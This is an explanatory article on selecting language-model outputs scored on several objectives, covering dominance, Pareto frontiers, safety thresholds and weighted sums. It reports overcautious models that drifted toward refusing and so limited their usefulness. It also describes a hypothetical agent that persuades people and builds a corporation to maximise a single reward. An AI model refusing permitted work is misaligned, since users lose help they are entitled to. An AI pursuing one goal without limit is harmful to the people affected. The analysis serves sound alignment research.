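# Selecting AI Outputs When Rewards Are Only Partially Ordered

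## Scoring outputs on several objectives

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and the companies that build these models mostly tell better answers from worse ones by scoring them. If each answer gets a single score, the scores rank any set of answers. But with several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, an answer may be more helpful but also more harmful than another, and the scores alone do not rank the two. Mathematicians call an order that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Unranked pairs matter because a company still has to choose one answer to send the user and decide which answers training should make more likely.

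### Five answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model produces five answers. Each is an output, meaning one complete response or action the system could give to the prompt. The five outputs form the candidate set, from which the choice must come. Each output has an illustrative score from 0 to 10 on each of two objectives, where higher is better.

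| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness of at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | no |
| B | 6 | 5 | yes |
| C | 3 | 9 | yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | no |
| E (a refusal) | 0 | 10 | yes |

The last column applies a safety threshold of 5, a minimum safety score that no gain on another objective can offset. A is the most helpful of the five answers but fails the threshold. B passes with a score of exactly 5.

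An output's score vector is the list of its scores, so A's is (9, 2). With m objectives, an output x has the vector (r₁(x), …, rₘ(x)). One output x dominates another output y if x is at least as good on every objective (rᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ(y) for every i) and strictly better on at least one (rᵢ(x) > rᵢ(y) for some i). B dominates D because it scores higher on both helpfulness (6 to 5) and harmlessness (5 to 4). Someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to pick D when B is available, however they weight them.

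Two outputs are incomparable when each is better than the other on some objective. Of the ten pairs that five outputs make, nine are incomparable. For example, A is more helpful than B but less harmless, and C is three points more helpful than the refusal E but one point less harmless. So many pairs are incomparable because the two objectives rank the outputs in nearly opposite orders: A, B, D, C, E by helpfulness and E, C, B, D, A by harmlessness. Only B and D appear in the same order in both rankings.

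The definition of dominance lets an output tie on some objectives as long as it wins on another, and most of the rankings it produces can depend on such ties. *GPDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models under conflicting rewards, counts ranked pairs over the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both runs used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The count includes only pairs in which a filter for conflicting rewards had removed at least one response. In one run, dominance ranked 52,421 pairs, while a stricter rule that required improvement on both rewards ranked 6,374. In the other run, 88% of the pairs that dominance ranked involved a tie on one reward. Results from one small model with two rewards are weak evidence for a general figure, but the gap is large enough that the choice of definition matters in practice.

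### Partial orders, ties and duplicates

The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y on every objective. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) lists the three properties that make this relation on score vectors a partial order. It is reflexive, meaning every vector is at least as good as itself. It is antisymmetric, meaning that if two vectors are each at least as good as the other, they are the same vector. It is also transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as D, and D is at least as good as some sixth answer with the vector (4, 3), then B is at least as good as that sixth answer. Dominance is the strict version of this relation, so no vector dominates itself.

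A total order also requires that, for any two elements, one is at least as good as the other. Ordinary numbers meet this requirement, so helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone ranks all five answers. Pairs of scores can fail it, which is why the two objectives together do not fully rank the five.

Giving two outputs the same reward because they are incomparable is a mistake, since incomparability, unlike equality, does not carry over from pair to pair. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with three computer programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first therefore dominates the third, while the second is incomparable with both. If each incomparable pair counted as a tie, the first program would equal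 the second and the second would equal the third. The first would then have to equal the third, and the rewards would not reflect an improvement that the tests had verified. The same thing happens in the five-output example. A is incomparable with both B and D, so treating those pairs as ties would make B equal to D, even though B beats D on both objectives.

Different outputs sometimes tie on every objective. For example, an answer F could be worded differently from B but have the same scores, (6, 5). Each is then at least as good as the other, but they are different outputs, so antisymmetry fails. The relation on outputs is therefore only a preorder, which means it is reflexive and transitive but not necessarily antisymmetric. Antisymmetry still holds for the score vectors, because B and F share the same vector. Emmerich and Deutz make the same distinction between the space of scores and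 the space of candidate solutions. Choosing a score vector may therefore leave several outputs to choose from.

Much of the mathematical literature, including their tutorial, minimises losses, whereas AI papers tend to maximise rewards. Negating every score converts one into the other. A's vector becomes (−9, −2), B's becomes (−6, −5) and D's becomes (−5, −4). B still dominates D, now because it is lower on both objectives. Negation doesn't change which outputs dominate which, but it does change the terms. An output that no candidate dominates is called maximal when using rewards and minimal when using losses. An output at least as good as every candidate on every objective is called the maximum when using rewards and the minimum when using losses. Some methods mix the conventions. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for instance, scores helpfulness as a reward and harmfulness as a cost, so only the cost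 needs to be negated before comparing vectors.

### Where the scores come from

Many scores begin with people comparing answers. The main reason, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Raters usually see two answers and mark on a scale which they prefer and how strongly. The five-point scale that Lambert prints has "tie" in the middle, while an eight-point scale from early work has no middle. Neither lets raters record that an answer is better in one way and worse in another, so they must pick a side or, on the five-point scale, call it a tie. Asking about each objective separately avoids this problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with workers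 writing prompts meant to draw out harmful replies for the second set. In *Safe RLHF*, raters judge the same pair of answers on both objectives. In an example from its training data, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The two responses are incomparable because one is more helpful, being more complete and better organised, and the other is more harmless.

People cannot compare every answer a model will produce, so developers train a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score any output. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model, add a small layer that produces a single number, and train the whole model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. This training depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally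 well. Such a shift doesn't affect dominance, which compares harmlessness only with harmlessness and helpfulness only with helpfulness. A threshold such as "at least 5", however, is meaningful only once the zero point is fixed, and comparisons alone cannot fix it. The labels in *Safe RLHF* also mark each response as harmful or not, and this kind of extra information can fix the zero point.

A developer could train one reward model on both kinds of comparison instead of using a vector of scores. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on a mixture. The mixed model did not consistently match or even come close to the specialised ones, which suggests that the two objectives interfere with each other during joint training. Using two specialised models does not fully separate the objectives either.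 Models trained for harmlessness did better on tests that penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise, so harmlessness data evidently carries some information about quality.

For some tasks, a program can check the outputs. A test suite runs generated code on chosen inputs, and in Lambert's example, a short script can verify that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g. Yamashita and colleagues call such checks verifiers, which return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three tests allow only eight different score vectors, so in a batch of more than eight programs, at least two must share a vector, and the preorder described in the last section becomes the normal case.

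### Where the scores do their selecting

The first use of scores is at run time, when the system draws several samples for one prompt, scores them and sends the user the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling. Some variants use comparisons. For example, the procedure in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) compares every pair of candidate responses and returns one that wins most often. Both methods leave the model unchanged, so a poor choice affects only one answer.

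The choice has longer-lasting consequences in training. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample outputs from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In this step the language model is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over all the outputs it could give. Each sampled output gets a number, its advantage, which the update uses to raise or lower that output's probability. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes the advantage by comparing each reward with the others in the same group of samples. If the update favours A, the model becomes more likely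 to give answers like A, including to users nobody is monitoring. It therefore matters whether the favoured output is a safe target, meaning one that meets the safety requirement.

Favouring the safest-looking output can make a model less helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that some of Anthropic's models had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which greatly limited their use. These models had drifted towards E. The paper attributes this to the data, which taught the models what to avoid but never showed them a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

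### One scale as the default

Picking the highest score requires a total order, and an advantage is a single number, so both uses lead developers to put outputs on one scale. They also had theoretical reasons to do so. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem seemed to support this. It shows that someone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. But one of those conditions is completeness, which requires that for every pair of options the person either prefers one or is indifferent, and a partial order lacks this property. Lambert observes that measured human preferences may be neither transitive nor comparable,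 and that a preference model at best compresses many dimensions into one number.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues made an early case for several objectives in 2017, arguing that aligning AI with human interests is inherently a multiobjective problem. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley restated it on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, after Sutton and three co-authors claimed in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward suffices to explain intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues say Sutton had told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". *Reward is Enough* imagines an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to collect more. The paper presents this as a merit of simple rewards. Vamplew and colleagues see a familiar safety problem, an agent that pursues one quantity without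 limit, and they propose adding objectives for safety, law and social norms beside the main one. An agent can't always maximise all of these at once, so someone has to manage the trade-offs.

*Reward is Enough* argues that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), the academic reply by Vamplew's group, contests this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a proof that in Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions, vector rewards, which have several dimensions, can express strictly more than a single reward can. A sceptic can reply that whatever rule picks an output from the vectors is itself a single, complicated objective. This is true of rules that compute a number from the vector, and for these the practical question is who combines the scores and when. If the designer combines them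 before training, the agent learns only from the total and has to learn again when people's priorities shift. In the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues prefer, the agent receives the whole vector and a separate function that describes what its users want, so the function changes when priorities do. They concede that this generally takes more computation. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, analyses 47 methods and concludes that training towards a single objective still dominates.

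## Minimal and minimum elements

When each output has a single score, we choose the output with the highest score. When each output has a vector of scores, "highest" can mean either undominated (maximal in rewards, minimal in losses) or best (the maximum in rewards, the minimum in losses). Being best is a much stronger property, and when objectives conflict, a candidate set often contains no best output.

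### Two definitions

| | Undominated output x | Best output x |
|---|---|---|
| In words | no candidate dominates x | x is at least as good as every candidate on every objective |
| In rewards r | maximal: no y has rᵢ(y) ≥ rᵢ(x) for every i and rᵢ(y) > rᵢ(x) for some i | maximum: rᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ(y) for every i and every y |
| In losses ℓ = −r | minimal: no y has ℓᵢ(y) ≤ ℓᵢ(x) for every i and ℓᵢ(y) < ℓᵢ(x) for some i | minimum: ℓᵢ(x) ≤ ℓᵢ(y) for every i and every y |
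| Among A to E | A, B, C, E | none |

A best output must be comparable with every other candidate, but an undominated output need not be comparable with any of them.

In the cleaning-products example, A has the highest helpfulness and E the highest harmlessness, so nothing dominates either. Only A is more helpful than B, but A is less harmless. Only E is more harmless than C, but E is less helpful. B dominates D, so the undominated outputs are A, B, C and E. None of the five is best, because a best output would have to match both A's helpfulness of 9 and E's harmlessness of 10. A sixth output G with the scores (9, 10) would be best. It would dominate the other five and become the only undominated output.

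Optimisation textbooks often use other names. *Multi-objective Optimization*, an appendix to an online textbook, calls a minimum "optimal" and a minimal element "Pareto optimal", so "Pareto optimal" is the weaker claim despite how it sounds. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe add that the objectives do not compete if an optimal point exists, and that there is a trade-off if there are several Pareto optimal values. Whether objectives compete in this sense depends on the candidates. Helpfulness and harmlessness compete among A to E, but not once G is available.

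The two ideas are easy to confuse because they coincide for ordinary numbers. If any two elements can be compared, an undominated element is at least as good as each of the others, and is therefore best. Some work on AI safety assumes that any two elements can be compared. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a web page that proposes a definition of optimisation based on orderings, requires that one of any two different elements be greater than the other. It also describes a person's values as a type of order. Under that definition, the two ideas are the same and cases like A and B cannot occur.

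### Existence and uniqueness

Every finite, non-empty candidate set has an undominated output. A search can find one by starting at any output and repeatedly moving to a candidate that dominates the current one. Dominance is transitive, so each new output dominates all the earlier ones and the search never revisits an output. Because the set is finite, the search must eventually stop, and it stops only when no candidate dominates the current output. Starting from D, the search moves to B and stops there.

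The same search also proves that every dominated output is dominated by an undominated one. *Vector Programming*, a chapter of lecture notes on optimisation with several objectives, calls this property external stability and notes that it holds for any finite set, even under a preorder. Restricting the choice to undominated outputs therefore loses nothing on the scored objectives.

A set of outputs may have no best output. The set containing only A and B has none, since each output is better than the other on one objective. If a best output does exist, it is undominated, because no other output scores higher on any objective. Any two best outputs have the same score vector by antisymmetry, since each is at least as good as the other. They can still be different outputs, like B and the reworded answer F.

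If two undominated outputs have different vectors, there is no best output. A best output would be at least as good as both but could not dominate either, so its vector would have to equal both of theirs, which is impossible. The choice then has to come from the undominated outputs, a practice the economist Amartya Sen defended as reasonable.

In a finite partial order, a sole undominated element is always best. Call it m, and take any other element y. The search that starts from y ends at an undominated element, which can only be m, so m dominates y. The argument applies to every y, so m is best. (If several outputs share a vector, it applies to the vectors.)

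In an infinite set, the only undominated output may not be best. For example, a set might contain E, with a helpfulness of 0 and a harmlessness of 10, and an endless list of outputs with a harmlessness of 0, where the nth has a helpfulness of 10 − 1/n (9, 9.5, about 9.67, and so on). Each output on the list is dominated by the next, and none dominates E, so E is the only undominated output. But E isn't best, because every output on the list is more helpful. The proof for finite sets fails here because a search that starts on the list never ends.

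In a finite set of candidates, such as the samples in best-of-N sampling, every candidate is either undominated or dominated by an undominated one. This can fail for the set of policies that training could in principle produce, which is usually treated as infinite. It still holds if the attainable score vectors form a bounded set that includes its own limits. Among the vectors at least as good as a given vector y, one then has the highest total score. Any vector that dominated it would also be at least as good as y and would have a higher total, so no such vector exists.

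### The cone tests

Both definitions have a geometric form, usually stated for losses. Plot each output as a point with one loss on each axis, and let K be the set of vectors with no negative coordinate. With two objectives, K is the upper-right quadrant. The set x + K is a copy of K with its corner at x, and it holds every point that x is at least as good as. The set x − K is the opposite quadrant, to the lower left, and it holds every point that is at least as good as x. For a set S of loss vectors, *Multi-objective Optimization* gives these tests:

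- x is the minimum of S if S lies wholly in x + K.
- x is a minimal element of S if x − K meets S only at x.

For rewards, plus and minus change places.

In terms of losses, B is at (−6, −5). No other output lies to its lower left, so B is minimal. D lies to its upper right, but A, C and E do not, so B is not the minimum. D is not even minimal, because B lies to its lower left.

In the same picture, the horizontal and vertical lines through x divide the plane into four quadrants. If no scores tie, x is minimal if one specific quadrant is empty, and it is the minimum if three specific quadrants are empty. With d objectives there are 2ᵈ such regions. Being minimal still requires only one empty region, but being the minimum requires all but one to be empty, which is 255 of 256 for eight objectives.

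*Vector Programming* also defines a weakly minimal element, an output for which no candidate is strictly better on every objective. This test is looser because it uses only the interior of the quadrant. Every minimal element is weakly minimal, but the converse is false. For example, A dominates an extra output with the rewards (9, 1) because A is just as helpful and more harmless. But no candidate beats that output on both objectives, so it is weakly minimal, and a filter that removes only outputs beaten on every objective would keep it.

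### Best outputs and weights

A best output has the highest weighted sum of scores whenever all the weights are positive. Suppose x is best and y has a different score vector. Then rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) is nonnegative for every objective i and positive for at least one. With positive weights, the weighted sum of these differences is positive, so x has a higher total than y.

The converse is also true. If x is not best, some candidate y scores higher than x on some objective. If that objective has a weight of 1 and the others have small enough positive weights, y's total is higher than x's. An output is therefore at the top under every positive weighting exactly when it is best.

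Among the five original outputs, the winner changes with the weights. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, A wins with 8.3. If both weights are 0.5, C wins with 6. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, E wins with 9. G would win in all three cases. People who disagree about how much harmlessness matters can therefore agree on G without settling that disagreement, but they may choose differently among A to E. Any output that wins under positive weights is undominated, but some undominated outputs do not win under any weighting.

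### How often a best output exists

A simple model gives a baseline. Suppose there are N candidates and d objectives, each objective ranks the candidates in random order, the rankings are independent of one another, and no scores tie. A given output has a 1/N chance of being top on one objective and a 1/Nᵈ chance of being top on all d. At most one output can be best, so the chances for the N outputs add up:

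P(a best output exists) = N × N⁻ᵈ = N¹⁻ᵈ

For 16 samples and two objectives, the probability that one output has the top score on every objective is 1/16. With a third objective, it falls to 1/256. Drawing more samples raises the top score on each objective on average, but makes it less likely that one output has all the top scores.

The expected number of undominated outputs takes one more step. With two objectives, line up the outputs from most to least helpful. The kth output in the line is undominated exactly when it is the most harmless of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about 3.4 when N is 16. With three objectives, the kth output in the line must be undominated among the first k on the other two objectives. Writing M(d, k) for the expected number of undominated outputs among k candidates with d objectives, this gives

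M(d, N) = M(d−1, 1)/1 + M(d−1, 2)/2 + … + M(d−1, N)/N

where M(1, k) = 1. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) states the fact behind this formula in terms of order of arrival. If points arrive one at a time, the number that no earlier point dominates has the same distribution as the number of undominated points with one more objective. The position in the line plays the part of the extra objective.

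| Objectives | Chance that 16 outputs include a best one | Expected undominated outputs among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1/4,096 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 1/268,435,456 | 15.2 |

With eight objectives, dominance removes on average fewer than one of 16 outputs. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) proves more generally that, among a large number N of points, the expected number dominated falls to about one once there are about 2 log₂ N objectives. For N = 16, this formula gives eight objectives.

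Sampling for longer doesn't help produce an output that beats all the others. *On Multivariate Records from Random Vectors with Independent Components* (2017) studies "complete records", which are new points that beat all earlier ones on every coordinate. With d objectives, the nth sample is a complete record with probability 1/nᵈ. For two objectives, these probabilities add up to about 1.64 over an endless series. The first sample always counts as a record, so a developer who kept sampling forever should expect only about 0.64 more. The paper concludes that with at least two objectives, the total number of complete records is finite with probability one, so there is a last one. Once a later sample beats that output on any objective, the set never has a best output again.

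People who label outputs face the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had workers pick the best of four language model samples. They observe that a labeller of summaries may have a clear view of whether each sample is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and complete, but often has to choose among samples that each have some deficiency. If those four qualities were independent and had no ties, four samples would include one that was best on all four only 1 time in 64. Two of the researchers, labelling the same summaries, chose the same one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But they agreed just as often, 62% of the time, when choosing the happiest continuation of a story, which is much closer to a single objective. The lack of a best output therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement.

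### Ties and correlation

The figures above assume continuous, independent scores, and real scores are often neither. Ties can make best outputs common. Suppose three tests check 16 programs, and each program has an independent one-half chance of passing each test. A program that passes all three tests is best, since no program can score higher. The chance that at least one of the 16 passes all three is about 88%, compared with 1 in 256 for three continuous scores. So if the tasks are not too hard, a developer whose only rewards are a few pass-or-fail checks may rarely have to choose between incomparable outputs.

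Positive correlation between objectives also makes a best output more likely. If two objectives rank the outputs identically, the top output is always best. *On functional records and champions* (2015) uses the term "champion" for an observation that is highest on every coordinate, and studies how likely one is as the sample grows. In the long run, this depends on whether the very highest scores tend to occur together, which ordinary correlation doesn't guarantee. *On Multivariate Records from Random Vectors with Independent Components* cites a proof by Goldie and Resnick that, for two objectives and under a condition on the distribution, the number of complete records is finite exactly when the extremes are independent in the limit. This result applies to jointly normal scores at any correlation short of perfect. A correlation of 0.9 would make a best output far more likely among 16 samples,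 but the chance would still shrink towards zero as samples were added.

Conflict between objectives has the opposite effect. If two objectives rank the outputs in exactly opposite orders, every output is undominated. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses a milder conflict, in which points are spread evenly over the region where the coordinates are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so a very high score on one coordinate leaves little room for the others. The number of undominated points then grows roughly like N to the power 1 − 1/d, as does the number of points that no earlier point dominates. For two objectives, the expected number of undominated points is roughly √(πN) − 1. That is about 6 for 16 samples, compared with 3.4 under independence, and about 55 for 1,000 samples, compared with 7.5.

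The two scores conflict in the cleaning-products example, where four of the five outputs are undominated, compared with an average of 2.3 if the scores were independent. Requests for dangerous information probably often produce this kind of conflict, because the details that make an answer helpful can also make it harmful. For a request such as a soup recipe, the two scores may hardly conflict.

### Undominated does not mean safe

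A is undominated, yet its harmlessness of 2 is well below the threshold of 5. Now add an output H with the scores (2, 8). C dominates H, because C is more helpful and more harmless, yet H passes the threshold comfortably. Among these six outputs, every combination occurs:

| | Passes the threshold | Fails the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated | B, C, E | A |
| Dominated | H | D |

Neither property implies the other, because dominance depends on the other candidates, while the threshold is a fixed standard. An output that is strictly the most helpful is always undominated, however harmful it is. Even a best output can be unsafe if the alternatives are worse. For example, if the only candidates were D and an answer at (4, 3), D would be best but would still fail the threshold.

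Adding objectives makes it easier for an output to be undominated. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* relies on the fact that, when scores do not tie, a point that is undominated on some objectives stays undominated when others are added. A dominated point, however, often becomes undominated. Suppose a developer adds a brevity score and gives D a 9 and B a 6. B no longer dominates D, so D becomes undominated even though its harmlessness score is still 4.

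Using the threshold together with dominance avoids these problems, and the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Any output that dominates a passing output is at least as harmless, so it passes too. Removing unsafe outputs first therefore leaves the same set, B, C and E, as finding the undominated outputs first. For the same reason, if any candidate passes, at least one undominated output does. Both results depend on harmlessness being one of the scores that define dominance. If the developer compared outputs only on helpfulness and brevity and checked harmlessness afterwards, dominance could remove every safe output before the check.

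### The 2019 sign error

Everything so far assumes that the system looks for the right end of the order. Negating every score turns maximal outputs into minimal ones, so a single misplaced minus sign can send training towards the outputs it was meant to avoid. This happened to Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They were fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and one task was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. The reward for continuing passage x with text y was

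R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the original language model and β is a positive number. The second term, the KL penalty, reduces the reward for text that the policy is much more likely to produce than the original model is. This keeps the policy's output close to natural language.

A code change flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their account makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of R. That flip alone would have turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and the second would have turned it back into a penalty. The policy was then maximising −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), which favours fluent text with the lowest score the reward model can give.

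That text was sexually explicit because of the instructions to labellers, who were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the attitude expressed was positive. The flipped sign moved explicit text from the bottom of the order to the top. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocuous the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and found the problem only once training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a training run, much as Toyota's workers can pull an Andon cord to stop the production line. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats the account, but it comes from the same team and isn't independent confirmation.

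The labellers' rule resembled a safety threshold, since a cheerful tone was not supposed to make up for explicit content. But the rule affected the policy only through low values of r, which the sign error reversed along with the rest of the reward. A separate check that rejected explicit text outright would have kept working unless the same bug had affected it.

GPT-2's reward was a single number, so the flip swapped best and worst. With several scores, the effect can be harder to see. If a bug negated both scores in the cleaning-products example, the undominated outputs would be A, C, D and E, because these are the outputs that dominate no others in the correct order. Three of the four were undominated before the bug, so a developer who glanced at the list might notice nothing wrong.

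Reversing the sign of only one score can be worse. A developer who combined a reward with a cost, as in *Safe RLHF*, could forget to negate the cost. In the example, A has the highest helpfulness and the lowest harmlessness, so it would dominate all the other outputs if the sign of harmlessness were reversed. The most harmful of the five answers would then be the best output and have the highest score under every positive weighting. If best outputs appear far more often than the baseline of 1 in 16 for two objectives and 16 samples, a sign error is one possible cause worth checking, but positively correlated objectives would produce the same pattern.

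## The Pareto frontier and what weighted sums leave out

The Pareto frontier is the set of all undominated outputs in a candidate set. For the cleaning-products question, it contains A, B, C and E. A program can find the frontier from the scores alone, but choosing one output from it requires another rule, usually a weighted sum. No choice of weights selects B, the most helpful answer that passes the safety threshold.

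### Filtering and sorting

The simplest way to find the frontier is to compare all pairs:

1. Mark every output as a survivor.
2. For each pair of outputs, compare the two scores on every objective.
3. If one output dominates the other, delete the dominated one. If they are incomparable or have the same score vector, delete neither.
4. When no pairs remain, the survivors are the frontier.

N outputs make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair takes up to d score comparisons, so the total number of comparisons is of order N²d. The five answers make ten pairs, and only the pair B and D leads to a deletion. Sixteen samples make 120 pairs and 1,000 samples make 499,500, but checking that many pairs still takes very little computation compared with generating 1,000 answers. The program can also skip any output it has already deleted. For example, B dominates everything that D dominates, so D is not needed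 to remove anything else.

With two objectives and no ties, a faster method is to sort the outputs from most to least helpful and keep each one that is more harmless than all those before it. In the order A, B, D, C, E, the harmlessness scores are 2, 5, 4, 9 and 10, so the method removes only D.

Some algorithms also need to rank the dominated outputs. Non-dominated sorting does this in layers. Layer 1 is the frontier, layer 2 is the frontier of what remains after removing layer 1, and so on. Its best-known use is in NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a fixed number of candidate solutions, generates as many new ones each round, then discards half of the total. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2021) describes the procedure. For each candidate, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it and lists the ones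 it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form layer 1. For each candidate in layer 1, the algorithm then subtracts one from the count of every candidate on its list. Those whose count falls to zero form layer 2, and the process repeats.

Here is the result for the five answers plus H, which scores (2, 8), and another answer J, which scores (4, 3):

| Output | Dominated by | Count at the start | Count after removing layer 1 | Layer |
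|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, E | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| D | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H | C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| J | B and D | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Keeping the counts avoids comparing the same pairs again for every layer. According to *Merge Non-Dominated Sorting Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* (2018), the original NSGA needed on the order of N³d steps, and NSGA-II cut this to N²d. For 1,000 candidates, that is about a thousandfold reduction.

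Layers rank outputs that dominance leaves unranked. For example, A is in layer 1 and H is in layer 2, although neither dominates the other. A developer who treated the layer number as a measure of quality would prefer A, even though A fails the safety threshold and H passes it.

The last layer NSGA-II keeps may not fit in full, so it picks the candidates in that layer with the largest crowding distance, which measures how far a candidate is from its neighbours. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer by score, gives the two end candidates an infinite distance, and gives every other candidate the gap between its two neighbours divided by the full range. It then adds these distances across objectives. In layer 1, B gets 6/9 + 7/8, or about 1.54, and C gets 6/9 + 5/8, or about 1.29. A and E get infinity, so with room for only two answers, the algorithm would keep the most harmful one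 and the refusal.

That is reasonable for a method that, as Zheng and Doerr describe it, is meant to give a decision maker a varied set to choose from, but it would be a poor way to choose the answer a user sees. Even when the goal is a varied set, the method can lose parts of the frontier. In Zheng and Doerr's experiments on two standard test problems, a population exactly as large as the frontier missed about 20% of it on one problem and 40% on the other. They prove that a population four times as large as the frontier avoids such losses on both problems.

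### Weights on the five answers

A weighted sum turns each score vector into one number, so it always produces a winner or a tie. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness.

| Output | Scores | Weighted sum | Wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | 2 + 7w | w is above 7/13 |
| B | (6, 5) | 5 + w | never |
| C | (3, 9) | 9 − 6w | w is between 1/4 and 7/13 |
| D | (5, 4) | 4 + w | never |
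| E | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | w is below 1/4 |

D never wins because B always scores one point more. B never wins either, because it beats A only when w is below 1/2 and beats C only when w is above 4/7, and no weight satisfies both conditions. B comes closest to winning at w = 7/13, or about 0.54, where it scores 5.54 and A and C tie at 5.77.

Suppose a developer starts with w at 0.5, gets C, and finds it not helpful enough. As the developer raises w, C keeps winning until w passes 7/13, when A replaces it. Harmlessness then falls from 9 to 2, well below the threshold of 5. The developer never sees B, which would have been the obvious compromise.

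Removing unsafe outputs before applying the weights solves the problem in this example. Without A, B wins whenever w is above 4/7. If the system checks the threshold afterwards instead, A wins for any w above 7/13 but fails the check, so the system has nothing to send. The order of the steps therefore matters for a weighted sum, although it made no difference when the threshold was combined with dominance.

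### Supported and unsupported outputs

An output is supported if it has the highest weighted sum, possibly tied, for some set of strictly positive weights (*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, 2019). A, C and E are supported. B is undominated but unsupported.

Every supported output is undominated. Suppose x wins under positive weights but some y dominates x. As in the argument about best outputs, the weighted sum of the differences rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x) is then positive. So y has a higher weighted sum than x, which contradicts the assumption that x wins.

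The proof works only if every weight is positive. If w = 1, harmlessness has zero weight, so A ties with the extra answer at (9, 1), even though A dominates it. If zero weights are allowed, a winner may be only weakly minimal, like the answer at (9, 1).

A reward designer can break this condition without noticing. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent in a small grid that contains a goal and a patch of lava. In the paper, one policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some point. Of 1,000 random rewards that ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava, 90.5% led to dominated policies.

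In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so wandering forever totals −9, which is worse than falling into the lava. The reward appears to punish lava but in effect puts a negative weight on avoiding it. Zhou and colleagues fix this by keeping the total for endless wandering above the lava reward and below the goal reward, which makes both implied weights positive.

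The converse of the theorem is false, as B shows. On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line for fixed weights. As this line slides up and to the right, the last output it touches is the winner. The segment from A to C passes through (6, 5.5), half a point above B, so the line always reaches A or C after it has passed B. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) describes this using the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the points. Supported points lie on the hull's boundary and unsupported ones lie in its interior.

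If B's harmlessness were 5.5, B would lie on the segment and be supported, but it could only tie with A and C, and only at w = 7/13. At 5.6, B would win outright, but only for w between about 0.531 and 0.545. So a developer who tries w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on can miss some supported outputs too.

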